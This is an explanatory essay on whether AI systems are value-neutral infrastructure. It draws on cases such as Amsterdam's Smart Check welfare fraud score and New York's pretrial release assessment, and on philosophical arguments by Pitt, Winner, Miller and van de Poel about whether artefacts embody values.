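# Are AI systems neutral infrastructure? Hidden values and institutional priorities in their design, data and use

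## What values, bias and infrastructure mean in an AI system

Governments, companies and members of the public use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to sort people, set priorities and answer questions. Sellers and buyers often present these systems as neutral technical equipment, like a water main that carries whatever people send through it, so that right and wrong are matters only for the people. Critics reply that the equipment itself favours some ends and some groups. Jeff de Kleijn and Antoine Fourmont-Fingal argue in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the apparent neutrality of AI is the dominance of hidden values. Much of the dispute depends on what "value", "bias", "infrastructure" and especially "neutral" mean, and examining the parts of a working system is the easiest way to define them.

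### The parts of a predictive system

Between 2019 and 2023 the city of Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model that gave every welfare application a risk score to help staff decide which to investigate. The city released the code and documents to journalists, so the choices behind the score are on record.

Before an AI system is designed, someone has to choose the problem it will address. In the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in a public list of government algorithms, Amsterdam said its welfare algorithm was meant to prevent unjustified payments, spare residents debts and needless investigations, and keep welfare affordable. According to internal documents described in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. Hans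 de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. Much the same technique might have worked for that purpose, but the city had chosen a different problem.

Analysts have to translate a problem stated in ordinary words into something a computer can predict. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe how they choose a target variable, which is the quantity the model will predict, or a measurable proxy where nobody has measured that quantity. An employer who wants "good" sales staff may settle for predicted sales figures, because sales are easier to measure than charm. Amsterdam's welfare fraud algorithm predicted whether an application was "investigation worthy". The label came from past casework, and the city admitted that it was open to subjective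 interpretation, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. A system with a very similar job can have a different target. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated a score for American food benefits whose target was a payment wrong by more than $56 in either direction, so underpayments counted as much as overpayments.

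Designers also choose the categories into which the system sorts people. Smart Check used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age. A cruder Dutch profile, which scored students for the risk of improperly receiving a college grant, shows how much a category can affect a score. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) gives the formula, which adds two factors that depend on age and distance from the parents' home, then multiplies the sum by a factor for type of education. That last factor is 1.0 for higher professional education and 1.2 for the lowest levels of vocational training. If the first two factors add up to 70, a student in higher professional education scores 70, which is "high risk". A student at the lowest vocational levels scores 84, which is "very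 high risk", a band that starts at 80.

Training data are the past cases from which a model learns. Smart Check learned from 3,400 earlier investigations, so if caseworkers had wrongly suspected one group more often than another, the model could learn to do the same. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2014) argues more generally that data can pass on the prejudices of earlier decision-makers.

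Past decisions also distort data in a way that involves no prejudice. Zhang and Coston (2026) call this decision dependency in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* Suppose a child-welfare office wants to know how likely a child is to come to harm if nobody steps in. Its files include children who did well because the office helped them. A model that fits the files accurately will give similar children low risk scores, and the office may then withhold the help that worked. The office wants E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without intervention for a child with characteristics X. The model estimates E[Y | X], the expected outcome under the office's past mix of decisions. One fix is to train only on children who got no intervention. This works if there are enough such children of every kind, and if, among children with the same recorded characteristics, the office's choice of whom to help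 was unrelated to how they would have fared without help.

Next, someone sets a threshold, the score above which the system flags a case. In Amsterdam it was 0.56. The data don't determine this number. A lower threshold catches more faulty applications but also leads to investigations of more people who did nothing wrong, so whoever sets it is trading one harm against another. The threshold is also easy to get wrong for technical reasons. More than half of Amsterdam's training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population. Lighthouse Reports suspects that this mismatch made the threshold too low for real applicants when the city tried the model in 2023.

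Last, an institution decides what to do with a score. In Amsterdam, a flag did not itself reject anybody. One employee checked whether the flag made sense, another investigated, and a third made the decision. But investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. The same score could instead have prompted a phone call offering help with the form, which would have affected the applicant very differently.

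### The parts of a language model

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, produces text by predicting what is likely to come next. People shape it through choices made in several places, rather than by writing down a single target such as "investigation worthy".

An AI model is first trained on very large collections of journalism, law, fiction, religious teaching, argument and everyday talk. Common material influences the model more than rare material. Neuman (2026) notes in *Justice After Identity* that if a model regularly appeals to rights, tolerance and inclusion, this may be partly because of the genres that dominate its training text.

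Post-training is the later stage in which developers shape how the model behaves. They can have people write good answers for the model to imitate, or ask raters which of two answers is better and adjust the model towards the preferred kind. They can also write principles and have the model use them to criticise and revise its own drafts. Neuman objects to treating this as plain engineering, since someone must choose the raters and the principles. A model trained to please a pool of raters is aligned with those raters, but it may not be just.

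A deployed model usually receives instructions hidden from the user, called a system prompt, before it receives the user's words. *Position is Power* (Singh, 2025) describes how the company that makes a model sets foundational instructions and how other firms then add their own, without seeing one another's additions. These instructions take precedence over what the user types. People have extracted some of them from running systems. According to *From Bias to Positionality* (2026), they cover identity, values, safety and communication style, though models do not always follow them.

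The user's prompt comes last, and its wording matters a great deal. Zhang and Coston asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction code for settings with the decision dependency described above. Without a hint, none of the six earlier models dealt with the problem in the child-welfare or healthcare tasks, while the five newer models did so in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of healthcare responses. When the prompt spelled out the target, the assumption behind it and the procedure, the figure was 99–100%. A system's default is what it assumes or does unless the user specifies otherwise, and most users do not know enough to do so.

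Even experts tend to accept the outcome measure an AI agent favours. Zhang and Coston cite a randomised study at Anthropic in which 92% of expert analysts chose the measure their agent had been told to favour. The target variable of a future benefits score may well start as a language model's default choice.

### Values, assumptions, priorities and bias

A value is a standard for judging some situations as better than others. For example, Amsterdam's officials believed that the burden of wrongful investigations should fall evenly on different groups. This value is easy to identify because the officials stated it.

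Many values are harder to spot. A normative assumption is an unstated judgement about what is good, fair, normal or owed that a system depends on to work as it does. The student-grant formula depends on the judgement that officials may count a student's type of schooling against the student, but the formula can be calculated without anyone writing that judgement down.

An institutional priority is an aim of the organisation that builds, buys or supplies data to a system, and it shapes what the system does. American food benefits offer a clean example. A federal law of 2025 will make states pay part of the benefit costs if their payment error rate reaches 6%. The bills start in October 2027, and for some states they could exceed a billion dollars a year. Chohlas-Wood designed the simulation around that pressure, and the score's target closely follows the kind of error the government counts.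 It would be a mistake to assume that such priorities always work against claimants. Because the federal measure includes underpayments, a state that wants to protect its budget has a reason to find households it has shortchanged. (It also has a reason to restrict eligibility, which some states have considered.)

"Bias" has at least two meanings that people tend to confuse. In statistics, an estimate is biased if it misses systematically in one direction. In the moral sense, which Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum set out in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), a system is biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. This second meaning depends on what counts as unfair. As Neuman points out, a charge of bias presupposes a baseline, such as equal treatment, need or the repair of past wrongs, and people who choose different baselines will disagree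 about whether the same output is biased.

Friedman and Nissenbaum sort bias by where it comes from:

- **Pre-existing bias** comes from society, or from the people who commission and build the system. Arrest records are the standard example. If police arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct, a model that uses arrests as a proxy for crime will reproduce the difference. Passi and Barocas add that the test data usually carry the same faulty labels, so the model will pass its tests.
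- **Technical bias** comes from the limits of the machinery or from the way designers turn a human matter into a procedure. Friedman and Nissenbaum's example is the airline reservation terminal. Its screen could show only a few flights at a time, and travel agents mostly booked from the first screen, so the sorting rule cost some airlines business.
- **Emergent bias** appears only in use, when the users or the society around a system differ from what its designers expected. The American programme that matches new doctors to hospitals dates from a time when few medical graduates were married to each other. Once such couples became common, a procedure built for single applicants served them badly.

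These origins matter in practice because the remedies differ. Better records might fix the arrest problem but would not fix the airline screen. An inspection before launch would have found little wrong with the doctors' match.

### Infrastructure

The sociologist Susan Leigh Star argues in *Infrastructure and ethnographic practice* (2002) that infrastructure is relational, meaning that a thing is infrastructure for particular people in a particular practice. She thought the ordinary definition, whatever other things run on, such as railways, plumbing and electricity, was too shallow. For example, the graphics of the World Wide Web supported most users but were a barrier to blind users. Similarly, a road surface is in the background for a driver, but a highway engineer works on it directly.

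Star and Karen Ruhleder drew up a list of nine properties while studying a computer system for biologists who work on worms. Infrastructure is embedded in other structures and social arrangements. It is transparent, in the sense that people use it without reassembling it for each task. It has reach beyond a single site or occasion. Newcomers learn it as part of joining a community, and it both shapes and follows that community's conventions. It embodies standards, which let it plug into other tools. It rests on an installed base and inherits that base's limits, as the computer keyboard inherited the typewriter's layout. It becomes visible when it breaks down. And people fix it a piece at a time, because nobody runs the whole from above. (Readers of AI policy should beware of "transparent", which there means open to inspection. Star's transparent system is one that users look straight through.)

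The International Classification of Diseases, the World Health Organization's list of codes, has most of these properties. Doctors and insurers use it worldwide, and hardly anyone thinks about it. Star found Western, middle-class concerns in its categories. The version Star studied had a code for falling off a commode but none for falling off an elephant. It recognised addiction to absinthe but not to sniffing petrol, a serious problem among urban Aboriginal youth in Australia. A hospital that trains a model on coded records builds on this installed base, including its gaps.

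AI systems fit Star's description of infrastructure to different degrees. Smart Check was part of an existing chain of caseworkers and relied on old investigations, but it was a pilot that the city could switch off. A language model that thousands of other products use fits the description much better. Embedding a system can also create a feedback loop between the system and its data. Siegel Family Endowment's *AI as Multidimensional Infrastructure* gives the example of a city that places surveillance cameras where police already respond most often. The cameras lead to more police calls there, and the new records seem to confirm that the cameras were in the right place.

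### Four meanings of "neutral"

Someone who calls an AI system neutral may mean that the software itself contains no values. This is a claim about what software is, not about how well or fairly it works. Someone who holds this view can accept that Smart Check treated some applicants worse than others and still argue that the values belonged entirely to the officials who chose the target and the threshold.

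A different claim is that the system's inferences use only epistemic values, which are standards for finding the truth, such as accuracy and consistency. Engineers come close to this when they tune a model only for accuracy. But such a model can be very accurate at predicting the wrong thing, such as arrests when it is meant to predict crime.

People often call a system neutral when its outputs favour no side. A neutral chatbot would treat opposed political positions with equal care, and a neutral risk score would treat groups alike, but there are different ways to measure whether groups are treated alike, and they can conflict. Lighthouse Reports obtained figures for the first version of Smart Check. Among applicants whose applications did not warrant investigation, the model wrongly flagged 43.88% of those without Dutch nationality and 25.86% of the Dutch, which looks like bias against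 foreigners. But among the applicants it flagged, it was wrong about 39.60% of the Dutch and 33.33% of the others, which looks like bias against the Dutch. Both calculations are correct. They differ because the two groups had different base rates, meaning the share of a group that has the predicted property. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch cases and 47% of the Dutch ones were labelled "investigation worthy". When base rates differ, an imperfect model generally cannot equalise every such measure, so the city had to choose one. It chose the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged, which in this version was 17.68% for non-Dutch applicants and 13.70% for Dutch ones.

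Finally, "neutral" can mean that everyone gets access on equal terms, as with a public road. Brey (1998) lists equal access among the moral questions that people usually ask about computers while taking their design for granted. Equal access is separate from the other meanings of "neutral". A chatbot could be even-handed about politics but work well only in English or only for people who can pay, while one that is free to everyone in every language could still give slanted answers.

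There are three main views about where the values are. The first, defended by the philosopher Joseph Pitt, is that tools are neutral and only the people who use them have values. The second is that designers build values into a system, sometimes without realizing it and sometimes on purpose. *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* describes a method for embedding chosen values in new technology. The third is that values belong to the whole arrangement of people, rules and machines. On this view, a score like Amsterdam's has no values apart from the caseworkers, records and welfare law around it.

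## The case that AI is a neutral tool

Many people think the neutrality of technology is too obvious to need an argument. *Technology and Neutrality* (Heyndels, 2023) quotes the mathematician Hannah Fry: "No object or algorithm is ever either good or evil in itself." Fry's example is GPS, which began as a technology for nuclear missiles and now helps deliver pizzas. The linguist Noam Chomsky reportedly said much the same of the hammer, which can build a house or crush a skull. These examples only illustrate the view. Joseph Pitt argued for it in a 2014 essay that takes its title from the slogan "Guns don't kill, people kill".

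### Pitt's argument

Pitt defends the value-neutrality thesis, the claim that technical artefacts contain no values and that only their uses can be good or bad. The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, rejects the thesis but sets out Pitt's reasoning in steps:

1. If an artefact embodies values in more than a trivial sense, people must be able to identify those values empirically from the artefact.
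2. Nobody can identify values empirically from an artefact.
3. So artefacts either contain no values or contain them only in a trivial sense.

Pitt defines a value as an endorsement, by a person or group, of a preferred state of affairs that motivates action. Concrete and software don't endorse anything, so on this definition they are unlikely to contain values. Miller and Heyndels both object that the definition settles the question in advance. Pitt is a pragmatist, and pragmatists hold that a distinction means nothing unless it makes a practical difference. This suggests a reason for step 1, which Pitt never defends outright. If no inspection could distinguish a bridge that contains a value from one that doesn't, it is hard to see what we add by saying that a bridge contains one.

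Pitt's own example is a bridge, and it answers a claim by the political theorist Langdon Winner. Winner claimed that the planner Robert Moses made the overpasses on Long Island's parkways too low for buses, to keep Black New Yorkers who relied on public transport away from the beaches. Historians dispute the story, but Pitt's reply doesn't depend on whether it is true. Pitt imagines an engineering drawing of an overpass and asks the reader to point to the value in it. The obvious candidate is the clearance, but that is a distance, and the drawing contains many other numbers, such as the depth of the roadbed. Pitt's challenge is to find a principle that makes one number racist and another just a measurement. Pitt argues that looking at the finished bridge doesn't help either, because values, unlike bricks, have no colour or weight. Pitt adds that bus makers might have responded by selling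 lower buses, which would have carried passengers under the same bridges to the beach, whatever Moses wanted.

Pitt's challenge applies equally to AI. Nothing in Smart Check's code shows that its threshold of 0.56 reflects a judgement about how many innocent people Amsterdam may investigate. A reader would have to learn that from the city's documents or officials, and Pitt would say that the value belonged to the officials rather than the code.

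Pitt also asks whose values an artefact is supposed to contain. The president of Virginia Tech may see the university's football stadium as a source of prestige, while the players see a step towards a professional career and the students see everything that is good about the place. Pitt's explanation is that groups with different values are looking at the same building. Similarly, a city treasurer might see a fraud score as protection for public money while an applicant sees it as an accusation.

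Pitt can accept that designers' choices must leave some trace in what they make, which is why the conclusion mentions a trivial sense. Engineers who choose between a safe way to cast a ceiling and a cheaper one are weighing safety against cost, and the ceiling reflects their decision. But Pitt argues that all human decisions involve values, so calling the ceiling value-laden tells us only that people made decisions about it. Listing the choices behind Smart Check therefore does not refute Pitt. A critic has to show that the values are in the software in some way that matters, beyond the fact that officials chose them.

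Heyndels clarifies that an embodied value would not have to be obvious to everybody. A layperson can't tell from the code of the social network X whether it boosts its owner's posts, but a programmer might, and that would count as identifying the value empirically. So step 1 can't be rejected because values are often hard to notice. Heyndels also points out that Pitt's claim is about what artefacts can be, so a single possible counterexample would refute it. On a more modest version of the thesis, artefacts do embody values, but always conflicting ones that cancel out. Heyndels doubts that it makes sense to speak of values cancelling out.

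### "The bias is in the data"

People who defend the neutrality of AI often make the more practical argument that bias comes from the data. A learning procedure finds whatever patterns are in its records, so if it picks up a prejudice from one set of case files, it would have picked up none from a fairer set. On this account, bias is a defect that engineers can repair by collecting missing cases, correcting bad labels or adjusting the model.

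New York City provides some evidence that such repairs are possible. Since 2020 its courts have used the Release Assessment, a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to return to court if released before trial. The designers aimed to keep court attendance high, reduce detention and reduce racial disparities, according to *Redesigning NYC's Pretrial Release Assessment* by ideas42, a firm that worked on the project. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) examined 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023. The tool recommended release without bail or supervision for 87% of Black defendants, 88% of Hispanic defendants and 85% of white defendants. It also seems to predict well. In a recent check, 90% of the people who received this recommendation and were released attended every court date.

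The airline reservation screen is a problem for the argument that bias is only in the data, because it was biased even with accurate flight data. Amsterdam, too, might still have had to choose between measures of fairness if its labels had been correct. A defender can consistently answer that people make this choice and the software merely carries it out. But that is Pitt's argument, and a defender who uses it gives up the claim that all bias comes from data.

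### "Users supply the ends"

A general-purpose language model seems closer to a neutral tool than a system that scores welfare claimants does. The same model can help a landlord write an eviction notice and help the tenant contest it. Proponents argue that if it serves both equally well, the purposes must come from the users.

Even narrower technology has some of this flexibility, since Amsterdam could probably have used its technique to find unclaimed welfare. Zhang and Coston's experiment also partly supports the argument, because the models almost always wrote sound prediction code when the prompt was detailed enough.

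But when users can't specify that much, the default determines the purpose. It is also unclear who counts as the user. Amsterdam used a learning method and chose what to do with it, while its caseworkers used the finished score, which had a target already built in.

### Open trade-offs and the bail study

Another argument is that an algorithm exposes trade-offs that a human official would hide. In a debate in Cato Unbound, Caleb Watney argued that algorithms are morally neutral and that governments should use them where they offer more impartial justice. Laura Hudson replied in *“Neutrality” Isn’t Neutral* that even a biased person can make an exception or take a chance on someone, which a machine can't. Hudson wanted proof that algorithms are fairer before institutions hand decisions over to them.

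Bail decisions are a good place to look for evidence that AI can be a neutral tool. After an arrest, a judge decides whether to jail the defendant until trial, based on a prediction of what the defendant would do if free. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared judges' decisions with those of a machine-learning model. The comparison is difficult because nobody can observe how jailed defendants would have behaved. But cases reached judges more or less by chance, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The behavior of defendants released by lenient judges therefore gives some indication of how those jailed by strict judges would have behaved. In a simulation, the model's choices reduced crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Violent crime also fell,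 and the gains could be achieved while reducing racial disparities.

These two results also show what defenders mean by an open trade-off. Somebody has to choose whether to aim for less crime, fewer people in jail or some of each, and the simulation quantifies the options. Judges make the same trade-off in every case, usually without saying how.

Work on the same New York data shows how hard it is to reconstruct a judge's trade-off afterwards. In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) asked whether judges misjudged risk or simply had other priorities, such as leniency towards the young. Decisions alone can't settle this, because if a judge's preferences may depend on every fact of a case, any pattern of decisions is consistent with accurate predictions. So Rambachan and Ludwig had to assume which facts could affect preferences.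 They tried no facts at all, race alone, race and age, and race and whether the charge was a felony. For each assumption, they tested whether any such preferences, together with any private information the judge might have had, could justify the decisions. For at least 20% of the 25 busiest judges, no combination could. These judges treated high-risk and low-risk defendants too much alike.

In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) estimated the average risk of misconduct among white and Black defendants in New York. They attributed two-thirds of the gap in release rates between the two groups to the disparate impact of release decisions, which is not visible in individual decisions.

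A published score is much easier to examine than a judge's reasoning. According to the New York City Criminal Justice Agency's *Release Assessment*, the factors and formulas are public, and people can inspect, challenge and correct the assessment in each case. Researchers can also compare judges' decisions with the score. Goh and colleagues looked at violent felony cases in which the tool recommended release. Judges followed the recommendation for 43% of white defendants and 26% of Black defendants. About half of that 17-point gap remained after the researchers controlled for other factors. Judges gave extra weight to criminal records and unstable housing, which the score had already counted. The researchers couldn't tell whether the judges had looked at the score.

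Later research on whether algorithms decide better than judges is mixed. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* found that when judges overruled an algorithm's recommendations, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% did better in both accuracy and fairness. NBER's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), reports that the better judges considered relevant facts that the algorithm lacked, such as drug problems and whether a defendant could afford bail.

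A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, was less encouraging for algorithms. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,891 cases in which chance determined whether the judge saw a risk assessment's recommendation. Seeing it did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. Following it mechanically would have produced more unnecessary cash bail, and so would following Llama 3, an older language model. The results are interim, and the assessment used a fixed formula based on age and criminal history, so the trial does not overturn the simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues. But it shows that the simulated gains don't automatically carry over to another tool in another court.

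The trial's yardstick is also revealing. Ben-Michael and colleagues measure how badly a decision-maker does by

R = FN + ℓ × FP

Here FN is the share of cases in which a defendant goes free without cash bail and commits a new offence. FP is the share in which the judge demands cash bail from someone who would not have offended. The number ℓ is how bad unnecessary bail is considered to be relative to a missed offence. The judge alone was better than the tool alone when ℓ was 1.78 or higher. Below that the evidence was ambiguous, and the tool was not clearly better at any tested value from 0.01 to 100. Court data cannot determine the right ℓ, so whoever chooses it is making a value judgement, though others can at least see and dispute it.

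The comparative argument is a good reason to publish and test formulas, but a weaker reason to consider the tools neutral. A company that keeps its formula secret can hide a trade-off as thoroughly as any judge. New York's designers made their tool easier to hold to account by stating their aims, but keeping people out of jail and reducing racial disparities are still values. Pitt would say those values belong to the designers, not the tool.

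### Responsibility and open development

The thesis is appealing partly because it leaves people responsible for what they do. "Machines don't make you do anything", Pitt writes, so you can't blame the machine. On this view, an official who wrongly cuts off someone's benefits could not excuse it by saying that the computer decided.

Tools can still influence the people who use them. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 40% in marginal cases. The judges were still responsible for those decisions, but the people who designed the recommendations influenced what they decided. Heyndels warns that developers can use the neutrality thesis to escape responsibility for such effects.

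The thesis also supports open development. If only uses can be good or bad, the law should punish harmful uses and leave developers free to publish their tools. *On Guns and other Devices* describes the American National Rifle Association drawing this conclusion about guns. Watney's concern about AI similarly depends on who uses it. He considers governments more dangerous users than companies because they have more power over people and different incentives.

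But the neutrality of AI models does not imply that they should be open. A government can license dynamite because some buyers would misuse it, even if dynamite contains no values. Someone who thinks that AI models do contain their makers' values may want them to be open for that reason, so that other people can change them. The thesis does support a presumption that developers are innocent, since on this view making a tool is not wrong in itself.

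### What the neutral view must show

Defenders of Pitt's version have the most to prove. They must show that we can fully describe a system like Smart Check, including its purpose, without mentioning any standard that ranks some outcomes above others, or that any such standard is there only in the trivial sense. The argument about data holds only if records can be simply correct and an engineer who had such records would need to make no further value judgements about what to predict or which errors to tolerate. The argument about users holds only if people really choose the ends, even when they type a short question into a chatbot and accept whatever its defaults produce. The argument about open trade-offs depends on institutions publishing their trade-offs in a form that outsiders can check, which software does not make them do.

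## The case that design builds values into a system

Most philosophers of technology reject the idea that tools are neutral. They usually begin with objects that seem to favour certain people or purposes no matter who uses them. The best-known example, which Pitt attacked, is the low bridges over Long Island's parkways.

### Winner's overpasses

Winner observes in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* that drivers rarely think about the height of a bridge. About two hundred overpasses on Long Island are unusually low, some with only nine feet of clearance at the curb. Winner argued that Robert Moses chose this height to keep poor and Black New Yorkers off the beaches. If he was right, the bridges blocked buses so that nobody had to turn the passengers away, and they would go on excluding those passengers long after Moses died.

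Winner took the story from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses. In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, Joerges (1999) found that Caro's evidence for the motive consisted of two conversations, held decades after Moses began the parkways. One was with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses and was the only one of the two who could report an actual instruction. The other was with Lee Koppelman, a planner who had measured a bridge with a yardstick, got eleven feet and inferred Moses's motive from that.

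Joerges also gives more practical reasons for the low bridges. American parkways generally barred buses and trucks, so there was little reason to pay for higher bridges. People could also reach the beaches by other roads. Joerges doesn't present Moses as free of prejudice, and accepts that Moses blocked a railway branch to Jones Beach, but doesn't accept that racism is the only way to explain that decision.

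Woolgar and Cooper (1999), in *Do artefacts have ambivalence?*, replied that nobody can settle what Moses intended, and called the story a form of "urban legend". Joerges's rejoinder, *Scams Cannot be Busted* (1999), pointed out that urban legends have no known author or documents, while this story has both. Joerges added that the main complaint was that social scientists were using a parable to teach a theory, and that the theory was doubtful for any artefact. The complaint had never been about Moses's motives.

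The evidence that Moses chose the height of the parkway bridges to exclude people is weak. The ban on buses matters more to the philosophical question. If a rule already kept buses off the parkways, that rule excluded people, and the low bridges would have made a difference only if somebody had tried to lift the ban.

The case against neutrality can hold even if the story about Moses's bridges is false. As Heyndels points out, a single possible counterexample would refute Pitt, so an imaginary Moses who built the bridges for racist reasons would be enough. But this works only if the imaginary bridges would themselves embody racism, and Pitt would say that the racism was still in Moses. Critics therefore need to explain how a value gets from a designer into a thing.

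### The sea dike and the knife

The philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes offer an account of how design can build values into artifacts. Tollon (2021) explains it in *Artifacts and affordances* with two examples. A kitchen knife is for cutting, which may help someone eat well, but we can describe its function without mentioning health. A sea dike is for protecting land from flooding, and that function is hard to describe without mentioning safety because the function and the value it serves are almost the same.

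On this account, an artefact embodies a value if its designers made it for that value and if its design makes it serve that value when used properly. A bread knife can kill, but it does not embody that aim because its makers didn't design it for killing. A badly designed pacemaker meets only the first condition, because its makers meant it to help patients but it doesn't.

Van de Poel and Kroes therefore distinguish three things:

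- The **intended value** is the one the designers had in mind.
- The **embodied value** is one that they had in mind and that the design serves when people use it properly.
- The **realised value** is what actually comes about in use.

Amsterdam wanted the burden of wrongful investigations to fall evenly, but the first version of Smart Check did not embody that aim, because it wrongly flagged a larger share of non-Dutch applicants than of Dutch ones. A value can also be lost later, in use, as happened with New York's pretrial score. Its designers wanted smaller racial disparities, and it recommended release at similar rates across groups, but in violent felony cases judges followed that recommendation less often for Black defendants than for white ones. Someone who looked only at the designers' aims or only at the outcomes would have misjudged the tool.

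AI complicates this account because some systems keep changing after their designers have finished. Van de Poel says that a system can "disembody" a value its designers built in, meaning that it adapts until it no longer serves that value. Van de Poel's *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences* argues that self-learning makes AI systems harder to control than older technology and more prone to unintended consequences. Inspectors have to keep checking a model that retrains itself on new cases, because they can't assume, as they could with a dike, that it is the same as it was last year.

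The philosopher Michael Klenk objects to giving designers' intentions so much weight, and Tollon largely agrees. Nobody can change what a designer intended, so an artefact could lose its original value but never acquire a new one, even if everybody came to use it differently. Two engineers could also build identical objects for different purposes, and it would be unclear whose purpose counted. Worse, if intentions alone determine the values, the values seem to be in the designers' heads, which is Pitt's view.

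Klenk's alternative relies on affordances, the actions that an object makes possible or more likely for a particular kind of user. A desk affords writing to an adult and shelter to an animal. On this view, an artefact embodies a value if it makes valuable actions possible or more likely, whatever its designers intended. Tollon adds that affordances differ in force. For example, when British employers began enrolling workers in pensions unless they opted out, many more workers saved. This fits AI well, because a default that most users accept has a lot of force. But nearly everything makes some bad action easier. Van de Poel keeps designers' intentions in his account because without them a bread knife would embody killing.

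### Miller's reply to Pitt

Miller challenges both steps of Pitt's argument and the definition of a value behind them. That definition seems to settle the question in advance. Costa and Andrade (2024), in *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts*, point out that Pitt had promised to avoid this, because otherwise the neutral side would "win by default". Miller also denies that values have to motivate anybody. For example, someone can value the beauty of mathematics without wanting to do any.

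Miller proposes instead that a value is any basis for distinguishing between states of affairs and ranking them by how desirable they are or how things ought to be. This definition leaves open whether an object can contain a value, and it doesn't make every ranking a value. Smart Check ranked applicants by predicted "investigation worthiness", but that ranking by itself is no more a value than a list of cities by rainfall. The threshold is a better candidate because it trades one harm against another.

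Pitt's first step was that a value must be identifiable if it is there. Miller replies that values in technology are often effective because hardly anyone notices them. Bars that divide a city bench into seats stop homeless people from lying down, and most passers-by never think about why the bars are there, whereas a law against sleeping on benches might have provoked protests. But as Heyndels objects, this shows only that values are hard to identify, not that it is impossible. Miller's case therefore depends mainly on rebutting Pitt's second step, that nobody can identify values from artefacts.

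Miller thinks people do this all the time. Sometimes they can read the design documents. For example, the designers of a computer game for teaching girls to program wrote down autonomy and gender equity as guiding values. Otherwise people can ask why a feature is there, as Winner did about the overpasses. Pitt might object that this is reasoning rather than observation, but Miller answers that observation in science takes reasoning too. Without a theory, J. J. Thomson's discovery of the electron is only a report of water drops behaving oddly near charged plates. The comparison is only partly fair, because Thomson's theory made predictions that other physicists could test, whereas the theories people apply to a bench are partly moral, and further measurement may not settle a moral disagreement.

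In Pitt's example, a football stadium means prestige to the university president and a career to the players. Miller compares the stadium with a five-dollar bill, which is money only because people generally treat it as money, but doesn't stop being money when one person disagrees. The building itself also limits what people can plausibly see in it, since a university that cared nothing for football would have put up a few shabby rows of seats.

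Miller then gives a principle for finding values in an artefact. It has three conditions:

1. The artefact has a value-laden function.
2. It needs certain physical features to perform that function well.
3. Nothing else reasonably justifies those features.

If all three hold, the artefact embodies the value. This offers a way to tell the clearance from the other numbers in Pitt's engineering drawing. The depth of the roadbed has an ordinary justification, because the road has to carry traffic. In Winner's account, the clearance has none. But if Joerges is right about the bus ban and the cost of higher bridges, the clearance has one too, and the principle no longer shows that the overpasses embody racism. Miller avoids the problem by assuming, for the sake of argument, that Winner's story is true.

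Miller also gives an example that does not depend on disputed history. The philosopher Eric Katz studied the furnaces of the Nazi death camps, which had extra chambers to burn bodies faster and did not keep each person's ashes separate. Ordinary cremation gives no reason for such a design. Pitt can still say that the evil was the builders', but it is hard to explain the furnaces' design without mentioning mass murder.

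Miller also rejects Pitt's fallback claim that artefacts contain values only in a trivial sense. Miller argues that values in objects are special because objects last, so a structure can stay the same while law and opinion change. The New York subway, with its many stairs and few lifts, still keeps out many disabled people, and rebuilding it would be nearly impossible. Software can last too. In 2015 a thirty-year-old Commodore Amiga still controlled the air conditioning in nineteen Michigan schools, because a replacement would have cost at least $1.5 million. The argument is weaker for a pilot like Smart Check than for a language model built into many other products.

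Miller answers Pitt's point about responsibility with the case of Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and later armaments minister, who admitted exploiting technicians' belief that their work was morally neutral.

Miller concludes that engineers should refuse to make something with evil values built in, even in an emergency, but that if it were neutral, they would have to weigh its good uses against its bad ones. This last point is less convincing, because someone who thinks death camps are neutral objects can still see that every likely use is monstrous and refuse to build one.

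### A fraud score that uses nationality

Suppose a city adds nationality to the inputs of a welfare fraud score. Amsterdam left it out of its own. Miller's principle is about physical features, so applying it to an input extends it slightly, but Miller already doubts that anyone can sharply separate content from the hardware that stores and processes it.

Whether the score meets the first condition, which requires a value-laden function, depends on how we describe what the score does. "Investigate foreigners more often than citizens with otherwise identical files" is plainly value-laden. "Find faulty applications" sounds more technical, but that goal still depends on the judgment that catching errors is worth some intrusion into people's lives.

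The next question is whether the function requires the input. A score can't treat foreigners differently without using nationality or something that stands in for it, but it may be able to find faulty applications without either. Engineers can check by training the model with and without nationality and comparing how well the two versions do on the same cases.

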